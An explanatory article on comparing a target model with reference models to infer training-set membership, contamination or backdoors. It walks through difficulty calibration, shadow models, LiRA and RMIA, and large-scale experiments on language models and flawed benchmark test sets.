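# Comparing a model with a reference model to detect hidden influences in training

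## What a reference model is and what the comparison measures

Comparing a machine-learning model with a reference model is a way of finding out what went into its training. Most developers of large language models do not publish all their training data, and a finished model's behaviour seldom shows which documents or objectives shaped it. An investigator therefore compares the model under examination, called the *target model*, with a *reference model* that, as far as anyone knows, lacks the suspected influence. The investigator gives both models the same inputs and measures where they differ.

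Several fields use this method for different purposes. In privacy research and copyright disputes, people use it to find out whether the training data contained a particular document. Researchers call this *membership inference*. A document in the training data is a *member*, and any other document is a *non-member*. People who build or criticise benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, look for *contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. Security researchers look for a *backdoor*, a behaviour that someone planted in training and that a particular input, the *trigger*, switches on. Others compare a model before and after further training to learn what that training changed, which is called *model diffing*. The difficulty in all these uses is that two models differ in many ways at once, and the suspected influence is only one of those differences.

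### What there is to measure

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, its *weights*. It takes a text, cut into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. On the way it produces layer upon layer of intermediate values, the *activations*. The weights stay fixed from one input to the next; the activations change with every input. The last layer gives one raw score, a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary, and a formula named softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

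$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

An investigator scores an existing text by running it through the model and adding up the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that came next. This sum is the *log-likelihood* of the text, which is at most zero and usually far below. The *loss* is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, averaged over the tokens, so a low loss means that the model predicted the text well. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token with probability one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, and a token with probability one in twenty has a loss of 3.0 nats.

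Each training step computes the loss on a batch of text and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this step many times. *Fine-tuning* continues training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, starting from a *base model* whose main training is over.

### Why the target's own score misleads

A low loss on a text is weak evidence that the model was trained on it. Training lowers the loss on the training text, but loss depends mostly on a text's *difficulty*, meaning how hard it is for any similar model to predict. For example, a common phrase is easy for every English-language model to predict, whether or not the sentence containing it was in the model's training data.

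Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, ran into the problem when they tried to recover training text from OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. They generated 200,000 passages with its largest version and looked at those with the lowest loss. Some were real training text, such as a software licence that occurs thousands of times on the web. But GPT-2 also had low loss on the numbers from 1 to 100 and on "I love you" repeated many times.

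Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) later measured this weakness in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. They trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, and kept the other 25,000 pictures as non-members. Guessing membership from the loss alone was right 60% of the time, better than the 50% expected from chance. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where a guess of membership should be most reliable, only 48% were members. A low loss therefore could not establish that a picture was a member, although a high loss could rule it out, since the 1% with the highest loss were all non-members.

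The remedy is to ask how well some other model predicts the same text. Take two sentences, with numbers invented for the purpose:

| Sentence | In the target's training data? | Loss under target | Loss under reference | Reference minus target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thank you very much for your help." | no | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| "The Orvik ferry carries salt on alternate Thursdays." | yes | 3.4 | 4.1 | 0.7 |

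The polite phrase's loss under the target is about a third of the other text's, which on its own would suggest that the phrase is the member. But its loss is just as low under the reference model, and accounting for that reverses the ranking. The last column shows the *reference ratio*, which is the log-likelihood of a text under the target minus its log-likelihood under the reference, here per token. A value of 0.7 means that the target gave each token, on average, about twice the probability that the reference did. Real differences are usually much smaller. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measured an average effect of about 0.02 for documents that went through training once.

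Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, gave the subtraction its general form. For any score $s$ that is supposed to indicate membership, they compute

$$s^{\text{cal}}(x) = s(\text{target}, x) - \text{average of } s(\text{reference}, x)$$

where the average runs over one or more typical models from the same kind of data. An easy non-member scores high on both sides and the two cancel. What remains is whatever is peculiar to the target.

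### From DNA mixtures to shadow models

The idea is older than language models and comes from genetics. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, wanted to know whether a given person's DNA was present in a sample pooled from many people. They used some 500,000 sites in the genome at which people commonly differ by one letter. At each site a person carries a given variant zero, one or two times, a frequency of 0, 0.5 or 1, while the mixture has some frequency in between. Closeness to the mixture means little by itself, because a person with common variants is close to almost any mixture. So they measured two distances and subtracted:

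$$D = |\text{person} - \text{reference population}| - |\text{person} - \text{mixture}|$$

$D$ should average near zero over all the sites if the person is not in the mixture, but it comes out positive if they are, because their DNA shifts the mixture towards their own genotype. The shift at any one site is tiny, but the shifts add up over half a million sites. In laboratory mixtures of more than forty people, the method identified every contributor, including people who supplied well under 1% of the DNA, with no false positives.

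Two of the test's limitations recur in every later version. The reference population must match the mixture in ancestry, or $D$ will reflect ancestry rather than presence in the mixture. In mixtures of only two people, the test also flagged the contributors' parents and children, who were not in the mixture but resembled someone who was.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, applied the question to machine learning and described the work on pooled data as essentially the same problem. Because a commercial model's training set was secret, outsiders could not tell how the model behaved on its members, the records it was trained on. So they trained "shadow models" on similar data of their own, where they knew which records were members, and then trained a classifier to distinguish the models' outputs on members from their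 outputs on other records. They then used this classifier on the target model. On models of shopping behaviour, each trained on 10,000 records, its median accuracy was 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's, on test sets where half the records were members.

In this scheme, the auditor uses a shadow model to learn what members look like in general, but not how hard a particular record is to predict. Later methods address this by running the same record through models trained without it. The best known is the likelihood ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues.

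### Two hypotheses and a model that does not exist

An investigator can treat the question as a choice between two hypotheses: the developer trained the target with the suspected influence, or without it. Carlini and colleagues describe two "worlds", one containing all the models that training could have produced with a given example and the other all those it could have produced without it. The investigator has one model and asks in which world its loss on the example would be more likely. The influence can also be a leaked test or a planted trigger, and the measurement can be a test score or a pattern of activations.

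The ideal reference for this choice is the *counterfactual model*, which has the same architecture, starting weights, settings, and data in the same order, but without the influence. Nobody has this model outside a deliberate experiment. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem in terms of causal inference. For one model and one text, there are two potential outcomes: the text's log-likelihood after training with it and after training without it. Only one of them happens, so the other has to be estimated.

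One estimate uses averages over many models. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained 400 small language models for each of three text collections, each model on a random quarter of the documents. For each document, they subtracted the mean accuracy of the models trained without it from the mean accuracy of those trained with it. A news item in capital letters scored 0.65. Stock-market notices that follow a template scored about 0.04, because the collection held many near-copies and a model trained without one copy learned the wording from the others. The hardest texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them failed to learn them.

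Lesci and colleagues object that an average over many runs describes an architecture and a procedure, not the particular model that someone wants to examine. Their own estimate stays with a single model and uses its history. They record how much its log-likelihood rose on a batch of training texts from just before it trained on them to some later point, and subtract the rise over the same period on texts that it never trained on:

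$$\hat\tau = (\text{later} - \text{before})_{\text{trained texts}} - (\text{later} - \text{before})_{\text{untrained texts}}$$

This comparison gives the right answer if, without training on the first group of texts, the model would have improved on them as quickly as on the second group. No one can check this assumption directly. The result also holds only for a batch on average, not for any one text in it.

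### Four parts of a difference

With a real reference in place of the counterfactual, the measured difference mixes several things. A rough way to write it is

$$\text{difference} = \text{influence} + \text{spillover} + \text{other differences} + \text{chance}$$

The influence is the part the investigator wants: what training on this document, or with this trigger, did to the model.

*Spillover* is a change in the likelihood of texts outside the target's training data, caused by training on related texts. A model trained on a thousand physics papers predicts other physics papers better, including ones its developers never had. The relatives in the DNA mixtures are an early example. Banaei and colleagues found that, on scientific papers, spillover was larger than the effect of training on the paper itself.

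The two models may also differ in other aspects of their data or recipe, such as size, date of the training data, learning rate or how they split text into tokens. These differences distort the comparison when they affect members and non-members unequally. If the target's data runs a year later than the reference's, every text about that year's events will show a positive difference, whether or not it is a member.

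Two models trained with the same recipe still differ by chance. If their training runs differ only in the order of the data or in the random initialization, they end with slightly different weights, and so slightly different losses on every text.

A *confound* is anything other than the influence that could be mistaken for it. Choosing a reference model closer to the target reduces the differences in training recipe. To account for spillover, researchers usually score other texts of the same kind that were certainly not in the target's training data, and see how much those scores differ between the two models. Measuring the variation due to chance requires training more than one reference model.

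The sum is a simplification because its parts interact. How much training on a document lowers the model's loss on that document depends on which related texts came before it and how fast the weights were changing at the time. What counts as influence rather than spillover also depends on the question. The effect of training on a book's sequels is a confound if a novelist is asking about that book alone, but part of the influence if a publisher is asking about the whole series.

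### The kinds of reference in use

Retraining comes closest to the counterfactual. The auditor trains new models on similar data with a similar recipe but leaves out the suspected influence. To do this, the auditor must know the recipe and have a lot of computing power. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture. The largest had about a billion parameters, which is small compared with commercial systems.

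An earlier checkpoint, a copy of the target saved partway through training, is free to use if the developer has released one. It cannot have been influenced by data that came later. But the target's further training has also improved it at nearly everything, by different amounts on different subjects.

The natural reference for a fine-tuned model is its base model. The two share an architecture, a tokenizer and all of the main training, and differ only in the fine-tuning. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this sort that requires no training, only one pass of the text through each model. However, the comparison measures the effect of all the fine-tuning, including parts unrelated to the suspected influence.

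Outsiders often have only unrelated public models to use as references. Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried eight of them as references for Pythia, a family of open models. The best reference varied with the subject of the text and the size of the target model. One of the better performers had a training corpus that overlapped heavily with Pythia's, so it had probably trained on many of the same texts and was not a good example of a model without the influence. Losses per token are also not directly comparable when the models use different tokenizers. Mattern and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, call reference-based tests "highly fragile" with respect to the reference model's training data. That seems fair for unrelated public models, but less so for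 a base model or a careful retraining.

The last option needs no second model. The investigator scores the text twice with the target model, changing the prompt or the form of the text the second time, and treats one run as the reference. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* includes a version that compares a passage with the same passage in lower case, and Hayes and colleagues mention several attacks that track how the loss changes with the preceding context. Because both runs use the same model, they share the training recipe and also the suspected influence. The comparison therefore works only if the change makes the influence show more strongly in one run than in the other.

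### Error rates, and why rare cases spoil a good test

Comparing a model with any reference produces a score, and the test flags a case when its score is above a chosen threshold. The *true-positive rate* is the share of real cases that the test flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The *AUC* summarizes performance across all thresholds in a single number. It is the chance that the test scores a random real case above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

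A reference usually raises the AUC, but not always. When Watson and colleagues subtracted the reference score from a plain loss score, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.73 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.54 to 0.65 on a small set of credit records. On CIFAR-100, a harder image dataset where the loss alone already reached 0.91, the AUC fell slightly. Hayes and colleagues' attacks on language models trained under ordinary conditions stayed below 0.7, even with 128 references per attack.

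However, AUC can understate the harm an attack does to a few people. Carlini and colleagues give the example of an attack that identifies one member in a thousand with certainty and guesses about everyone else. Its AUC is barely above one half, but it completely breaches the privacy of the people it identifies. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, 0.1% or less.

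To judge how far to trust a flag, an investigator needs the test's *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are real. Precision depends on how common real cases are. Suppose an auditor checks 100,000 documents, 100 of which were in the training data, with a test that catches half of those and has a false-positive rate of 1%. The test correctly flags 50 documents and wrongly flags 999 of the other 99,900, so about one in twenty of its 1,049 flags is right.

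Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, give the general formula, in which $\gamma$ is the number of non-members for each member among the candidates:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{TPR} + \gamma \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

If non-members outnumber members a hundred to one, a test that detects nearly every member with a false-positive rate of 1% has a precision of only about one half.

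Banaei and colleagues used the exact counterfactual as their reference, which no outside auditor would have. Even so, their reference ratio caught only 3.8% of the documents that had gone through training once, at a false-positive rate of 1%. With the same test and threshold, fewer than 1% of flags would be correct if 0.2% of the candidate documents were in the training data, compared with 79% if half of them were. A flag on a document from a blind sweep of the web therefore deserves much less belief than a flag on one the auditor already had good reason to suspect.

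## The likelihood ratio attack and its many reference models

Watson and colleagues corrected for difficulty by subtracting a single reference model's score from the target's. This raised the AUC by up to about 0.1, but the effect depended on the score. The AUC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.68 to 0.79 when the score was the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly an example would still change the weights if training continued. With the model's confidence in its top answer, right or wrong, as the score, the AUC on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.85 to 0.71. A reference model can be confidently wrong about a picture that the target has learned, and then the two confidences cancel even though the picture is a member.

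Using more reference models helped a little. In a separate test, Watson and colleagues made their references by training the target model further on other data, so that it partly forgot its original training data. Using ten such references instead of one raised the AUC by up to 0.05.

He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?*, examined where the subtraction fails. They sorted CIFAR-10 pictures by their loss under the target. A very high loss is good evidence that a picture is a non-member, but after the subtraction, about half of the high-loss non-members looked more like members than before, some with a corrected score above 7. A score of 7 can occur when the target's loss is 2 and the reference's is 9, because the reference happened to be confidently wrong about a picture that neither model trained on. To address this, they kept the raw loss as a second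 piece of evidence and trained a small model to weigh it alongside the corrected score.

A difference of 7 should count for little if typical models' scores for the picture differ by that much anyway. Subtraction ignores this variation because it uses only the average of the reference models' scores.

### The attack step by step

The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues published in 2021, uses the spread as well as the average. It also needs models that did train on the example, to show what the target's score would look like if the example were a member. For an image classifier, the auditor proceeds like this:

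1. Collect a pool of pictures similar to the target's training data, including the picture in question. Draw many random halves of the pool and train one model on each half, copying the target's recipe as far as possible. About half of the models have then trained on any given picture, and the same models serve for every picture in the pool.
2. Run the picture through every model and record the confidence $p$, here the probability that the model gives to the correct label.
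3. Rescale each confidence with $\phi(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. Fit a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, to the scores of the models that trained on the picture, and another to the scores of those that did not. Each curve has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures its spread.
5. Run the picture through the target, rescale its confidence in the same way, and divide the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second:

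$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{target}};\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{target}};\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

A ratio above one is evidence that the picture was in the training set, and the auditor flags the picture if the ratio exceeds a threshold. Papers call all the newly trained models shadow models or reference models, although half of them were trained on the picture.

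Step 3 rescales the confidences because the raw values cluster near 0 and 1, while the rescaled ones roughly form a bell curve. The curve matters at very low false-positive rates, because an auditor with only 128 models that never saw the picture cannot directly observe what happens once in 100,000 times, but can estimate it from the tail of a fitted curve.

LiRA uses a likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test that sets a threshold on this ratio catches the most real cases of any test with the same false-positive rate. Applying the lemma exactly would require the probability of the target's complete weights under each hypothesis, which nobody can compute. LiRA instead uses the probability of a single number, the target's score on the picture, so it loses any evidence of membership that isn't reflected in that score.

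Suppose that the target has a confidence of 0.99 on each of three pictures, which is a rescaled score of 4.6. The other numbers are also invented:

| Picture | Mean score without it | Mean score with it | Standard deviation of both | Target minus mean without it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse seen from below | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 27 |
| Ordinary horse | 4.6 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
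| Blurred horse | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

Models score about 4.6 on the ordinary horse whether or not they trained on it, so that score isn't evidence either way, and subtraction correctly reflects this. But subtraction gives the other two pictures the same score of 2.6, even though models' scores on the blurred horse vary so much that 4.6 is not unusual for a model that never saw it. The likelihood ratio accounts for this variation, so it separates the two pictures.

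The probability of membership depends on both the likelihood ratio and the share of candidates that are members. With a ratio of 27, the first picture has a 96% probability of being a member if half of all candidates are members, and a 21% probability if one in a hundred is.

This procedure is the *online* form of the attack. A picture from outside the pool requires a new set of models, which takes a lot of computation. In the *offline* form, which takes less, the auditor trains models in advance without the candidate pictures and estimates how often such a model would score at least as high as the target did. For the three horses, the estimates are about 0.5%, 50% and 19%. Because the offline form doesn't estimate how a model trained on the picture would score, it will flag a score that is unusual for a model trained without the picture even if the score is equally unusual for a model trained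 with it.

### What LiRA caught in 2021

Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks on image classifiers and on a small GPT-2 model that had gone 20 times through half a million sentences from Wikipedia. Every attack that needed references had 256 of them. The table gives the share of members caught at a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Wikipedia sentences |
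|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Loss minus mean reference loss | 1.3% | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| LiRA, online | 8.4% | 27.6% | 1.4% |

On images, LiRA caught at least five times as many members as subtraction. Much of that gain came from details of the scoring rather than from better reference models. With the same models, rescaling the confidence before subtracting alone raised the share of members caught on CIFAR-10 from 1.3% to 4.7%. Querying each model with 18 flipped and shifted copies of an image, like those used to train the target, raised the full attack's share from 5.6% to 8.4%. On text, LiRA's lead over subtraction was small even after 20 passes through the data.

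Carlini and colleagues found unusual pictures easiest to detect. They put 1,000 of them into a training set of 50,000 and measured the gap between the two bell curves. The gap was small for ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, larger for photographs from another collection, and largest for pictures with deliberately wrong labels, which a model can get "right" only if it has seen them.

The references did not have to match the target exactly. LiRA worked equally well when the references and the target had no training pictures in common. Against a public 34-layer network, references with 18 or 50 layers caught 4% of members, compared with 5% for references of the same design. Changing the data source did more harm. When the target was trained on CIFAR-10 and the references on photographs of the same kinds of object from ImageNet, a much larger collection, LiRA caught fewer members at low false-positive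 rates. But its AUC rose from about 0.69 to 0.78, which Carlini and colleagues could not explain. A worse reference should not improve a test, so the higher AUC may reflect some difference between the two picture sources rather than membership.

### Managing with one or two references

LiRA improved little with more than 64 reference models and got worse quickly with fewer, because a normal distribution fitted to a few points is unreliable. Carlini and colleagues reduced this problem by using a single variance for all images, but training even a few reference models takes a lot of compute when the models are large.

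Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, designed a test for auditors who can afford only one or two. They called it RMIA, for robust membership inference attack. For a candidate $x$, the auditor divides the target's confidence by the average confidence of the references:

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{\text{average of } p_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

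The auditor then computes the same quantity for many other examples $z$ of the same kind that are not in the target's training data. The score of $x$ is the share of these examples that it beats by a factor of at least $\gamma$, which is one or slightly more:

$$\text{score}(x) = \text{share of } z \text{ for which } \frac{r(x)}{r(z)} \ge \gamma$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the score is the fraction of non-members with a lower ratio than $x$. If $r(x)$ is 1.5 and 990 of 1,000 non-members have a lower value, the score is 0.99. An auditor who flags every example that scores 0.99 or higher can expect a false-positive rate of about 1%. If the target is a better model than the reference, $r$ is higher for members and non-members alike, and the comparison with other examples cancels the difference. RMIA also doesn't need an estimate of spread, which one or two models could not provide.

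These are the results on CIFAR-10, with RMIA in its offline form and LiRA in its online form:

| References | AUC, RMIA | AUC, LiRA | Members caught at 0.01% false positives, RMIA | Same, LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.686 | not possible | 1.2% | not possible |
| 2 | 0.701 | 0.640 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.710 | 0.670 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 127 for RMIA, 254 for LiRA | 0.717 | 0.720 | 4.2% | 3.4% |

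RMIA's AUC with one reference model was already close to its AUC with 127, but the share of members it caught at a very low false-positive rate more than tripled between 1 and 127 references. A single reference is therefore enough to rank candidates roughly, but an auditor who wants to make confident accusations gains a lot from more.

Zarifzadeh and colleagues also found the offline form of LiRA much weaker than its inventors had reported. With the original code and 127 reference models, they measured an AUC of 0.55 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.67 in the 2021 paper.

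The comparison examples probably contribute less to RMIA's advantage than its description suggests. They turn $r(x)$ into a score with a known false-positive rate, but they cannot change the order of the candidates for a given target, because a candidate with a higher $r(x)$ always beats at least as many of them. Hayes and colleagues tried RMIA on a small language model with and without the comparison examples and found almost the same AUC. RMIA's advantage with few reference models more likely comes from needing only an average over them. An auditor who wants a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 needs at least 10,000 comparison examples.

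### LiRA under realistic conditions

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argued that most tests of LiRA had favored the attack in three ways. The target models were overconfident about their training data, and half of the candidates were members. Researchers also set the threshold using the target's own members and non-members, which an outsider cannot identify.

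To see what happens without these advantages, they trained 256 CIFAR-10 classifiers with a recipe like the original one and used each in turn as the target, with the others as references. On average, the classifiers' loss was 71 times as high on unseen pictures as on training pictures, although their accuracy differed by only six percentage points. A second set of classifiers used stronger *regularisation*, the standard measures that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. These included more varied distortions of the pictures and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. A third set used the same kinds of measures and started from a network already trained on ImageNet.

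To set a threshold without using the target's membership labels, Jebreel and colleagues found the threshold that gave the desired false-positive rate on each of the other 255 models and took the median. With a desired rate of 0.1%, they got these results:

| Training of the classifiers | Accuracy on unseen pictures | Loss on unseen ÷ training pictures | Members caught | Precision if 10% are members | Precision if 1% are members |
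|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 93.6% | 71 | 10.2% | 92% | 51% |
| Stronger regularisation | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.8% | 73% | 22% |
| Regularisation and ImageNet start | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.6% | 37% | 5% |

The more accurate classifiers were also harder to attack, so a developer gets much of this protection just by training a model well. The rarity of members lowered precision at least as much. If 1% of candidates were members, about half of those flagged as members were not, even for the overconfident classifiers.

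A stricter threshold improved precision but did not transfer well from one model to another. With a desired false-positive rate of 0.001% and 1% members, precision averaged 95% for the original recipe, 67% with regularisation and 49% with the ImageNet start. For the regularised classifiers, the actual false-positive rate averaged 0.033%, over thirty times the desired rate, with a standard deviation of 0.47%. Such a large spread around a small mean implies that a few targets had many false flags. An auditor with only one target would not know whether it was one of them. This problem never appears in tests that set the threshold on the target itself. At a desired rate of 0.001%, that method allowed no false positives, so the measured precision was 100% by construction.

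Jebreel and colleagues also checked whether LiRA flags the same pictures across runs. They ran the whole experiment twelve times with the same settings but different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. At a target false-positive rate of 0.001%, two runs agreed on about half of the pictures that either had flagged. All twelve runs agreed on 367 (7.6%) of the 4,833 pictures that at least one had flagged. Changing the architecture and other settings as well reduced the agreement further.

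LiRA's ranking of the pictures was more stable. The rank correlation between two runs was about 0.83, where 1 means an identical order. On average, 330 of the top 500 pictures in one run were also in the top 500 of another, and about 90% of those that dropped out were still in the top 6%. Many pictures lie close to the fixed cut-off, so small changes in rank can change many verdicts.

Error in the test explains only part of this disagreement. Each run trained new targets as well as new references, and two models trained on the same pictures may retain different ones. Jebreel and colleagues point out that unstable results across runs do not make a particular finished model safe. But the instability does mean that one run can't provide a definitive list of pictures that any such model would expose. Repeating the run is slow, since the 256 small classifiers took about 29 hours to train, compared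 with seven minutes for one.

### Thousands of language models

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and the language model that Carlini and colleagues attacked was small and trained on only half a million sentences. Until 2025 nobody had tried an attack with many reference models on language models trained on large amounts of text. Weaker attacks had done little better than guessing, but it was unclear whether they failed because they lacked reference models or because the language models revealed little about their training data.

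Hayes and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these explanations. They trained models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages. For each size, they trained the target and 128 references, each on a random half of the same pool of texts, so about 64 references trained on any given text and the other 64 did not. The largest models each trained on 51 million texts, or about 20 billion tokens. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, following the "Chinchilla" rule for making the best use of a given amount of computing power. Each model went through its data once, as is common in large training runs.

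An outside auditor could hardly hope for better references. They had the target's architecture and recipe, their data came from the same pool, and the auditor knew exactly which texts each had trained on. The AUC of LiRA still stayed below 0.7 at every size:

| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

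The AUC does not rise or fall steadily with model size. Hayes and colleagues had expected it to stay about level, since the amount of training data grew in proportion to the model. When they gave every size the same 8.3 million texts, larger models were more vulnerable to the attack. After one pass through the same amount of data, the 140-million-parameter model gave an AUC of 0.678 in one experiment and 0.573 in another, a difference they attributed to different learning rates.

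Adding more reference models gave diminishing gains. For the 140-million-parameter model, going from one reference to eight raised the AUC by a relative 13.3%, going from eight to 64 raised it by 7.6%, and going from 128 to 256 raised it by 0.2%. RMIA did better than LiRA with four to sixteen references. With four, its AUC was 0.643, compared with 0.594 for LiRA. LiRA did better with 64, by 0.678 to 0.658, and also with only one or two. Zarifzadeh and colleagues found the opposite with one or two references on images, so RMIA's advantage with very few references does not carry over to every kind of model.

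Repeating the training data made a much larger difference than adding reference models. Hayes and colleagues got an AUC of 0.620 after training a 44-million-parameter model for one pass over its full dataset. The AUC rose to 0.744 when they trained the same architecture for two passes over half of that dataset, keeping the total number of tokens the same. With a 140-million-parameter model and only 524,000 texts, the AUC was 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two, and close to 1 after thirteen.

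Even then, the improvement was mostly in the overall ranking. At very low false-positive rates, LiRA identified no more members after the second pass over the halved dataset than after the first, and at some rates it identified fewer. A higher AUC would therefore not have helped someone who needed near-certainty about a single text.

The most confident results after one pass were not very reliable either. The pool held about 14 million texts, half of them members. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest likelihood ratios under the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. If only 1% of the pool had been members and the test had behaved the same way, about 2% of the texts with such high ratios would have been members.

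### Good references and a weak signal

Hayes and colleagues' experiments largely rule out poor references as the main reason for LiRA's failures on their models. The target and references share a training recipe, which removes most differences between them other than their data. Because each model trains on a random half of one pool, texts related to a member are about as likely to be in a reference's training data as in the target's. Spillover from these related texts still makes models differ, but it no longer favours members. The comparison therefore measures the influence of the text itself against chance variation.

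A short calculation shows why extra references soon stop helping. Suppose that the loss on a text varies between models that never saw it with a variance of $\sigma^2$, the square of the standard deviation. If the auditor subtracts the average of $K$ such references from the target's loss, the variance of the result is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

The variance of the difference between the target and the average of the references is $2\sigma^2$ with one reference, $1.13\sigma^2$ with eight, and $1.01\sigma^2$ with 128. More references give a better estimate of what a typical model would do, but the target's own random variation still contributes $\sigma^2$ however many there are. LiRA keeps improving for somewhat longer than these figures suggest, because it has to estimate spreads as well as averages.

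The AUC also gives a rough idea of how weak the signal is. If both bell curves have the same spread and training shifts every text by the same amount $d$, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Under these simplified assumptions, an AUC of 0.683 means that training on a text shifts its loss by about two thirds of a standard deviation. For the billion-parameter model, with an AUC of 0.553, the shift is about a fifth of one. For the 44-million-parameter model, the second pass over half the data increased it from about 0.4 to 0.9.

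Real texts shift by different amounts. Hayes and colleagues found that texts from late in training were easier to detect than early ones, and that longer texts and texts with unusual words also tended to be easier to detect. For most texts, however, the verdict depended heavily on which model was the target. For each text, they took 64 target models that had trained on it and counted how often LiRA called it a member. The average over all texts was 54%, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

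A negative result from LiRA is therefore very weak evidence that the developer left a text out, since LiRA misses nearly half of the members in this experiment even at a threshold where false alarms are common. A positive result is stronger evidence, but only if the auditor knows the false-positive rate. Hayes and colleagues call establishing this rate an unresolved problem in practice, because it requires data or cooperation from the model's developer. For models of this size trained on their data only once, an AUC of 0.7 is better understood as roughly the best an outsider could hope for from this kind of test than as a typical result.

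This limit does not apply to every possible test. LiRA reduces each text to one average loss, and a score that used more of the model's output might provide more evidence. The chance variation can also be partly controlled for. Some of it comes from the random starting weights and the order of the data, and a reference model that had these in common with the target would share part of that variation.

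## OLMo 2 1B trained with and without chosen documents

Hayes and colleagues trained every model themselves, so they could randomly choose the texts for each one. People who test a released model usually can't do this. They use texts that were probably in its training data as members and look elsewhere for non-members, often among texts published after the developer stopped collecting data. Several attacks that need no reference model reached AUCs of about 0.8 on such test sets. When members and non-members came from the same source, attacks often did little better than guessing. These results started a dispute about whether membership inference works on large language models at all, and whether it could ever prove that a developer used a particular text.

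### Members and non-members from different sources

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined the test sets used to evaluate these attacks. They built "blind" classifiers, which look only at the text and never query a model. On all eight published test sets they tried, a blind classifier beat the best published attack.

WikiMIA, a widely used set, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events since 2023. A simple rule that calls a page a member if the latest date in it is before 2023 caught 52.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. The best published attack caught 43.2%. A word-count classifier trained on four fifths of the set caught 94.7% of members in the rest.

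Careful selection removed only part of the problem. One set used research papers from the online repository arXiv, with members from the last month before a model's training data ended and non-members from the month after. Papers from the later month were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which came out that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a formatting command for papers submitted to a conference with a deadline that month. Using word choice alone identified 2.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 2.5% for the attack. Another set contained only books first published between 1850 and 1910, all from the Project Gutenberg website. But the site had changed the format of its prefaces between the two collections, and the blind classifier identified 55.1% of members, about three times as many as the attack.

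These results show that the test sets can't be used to tell whether the attacks extract any information from the model. Das and colleagues recommend testing attacks on models whose developers randomly split the data into training and held-out sets.

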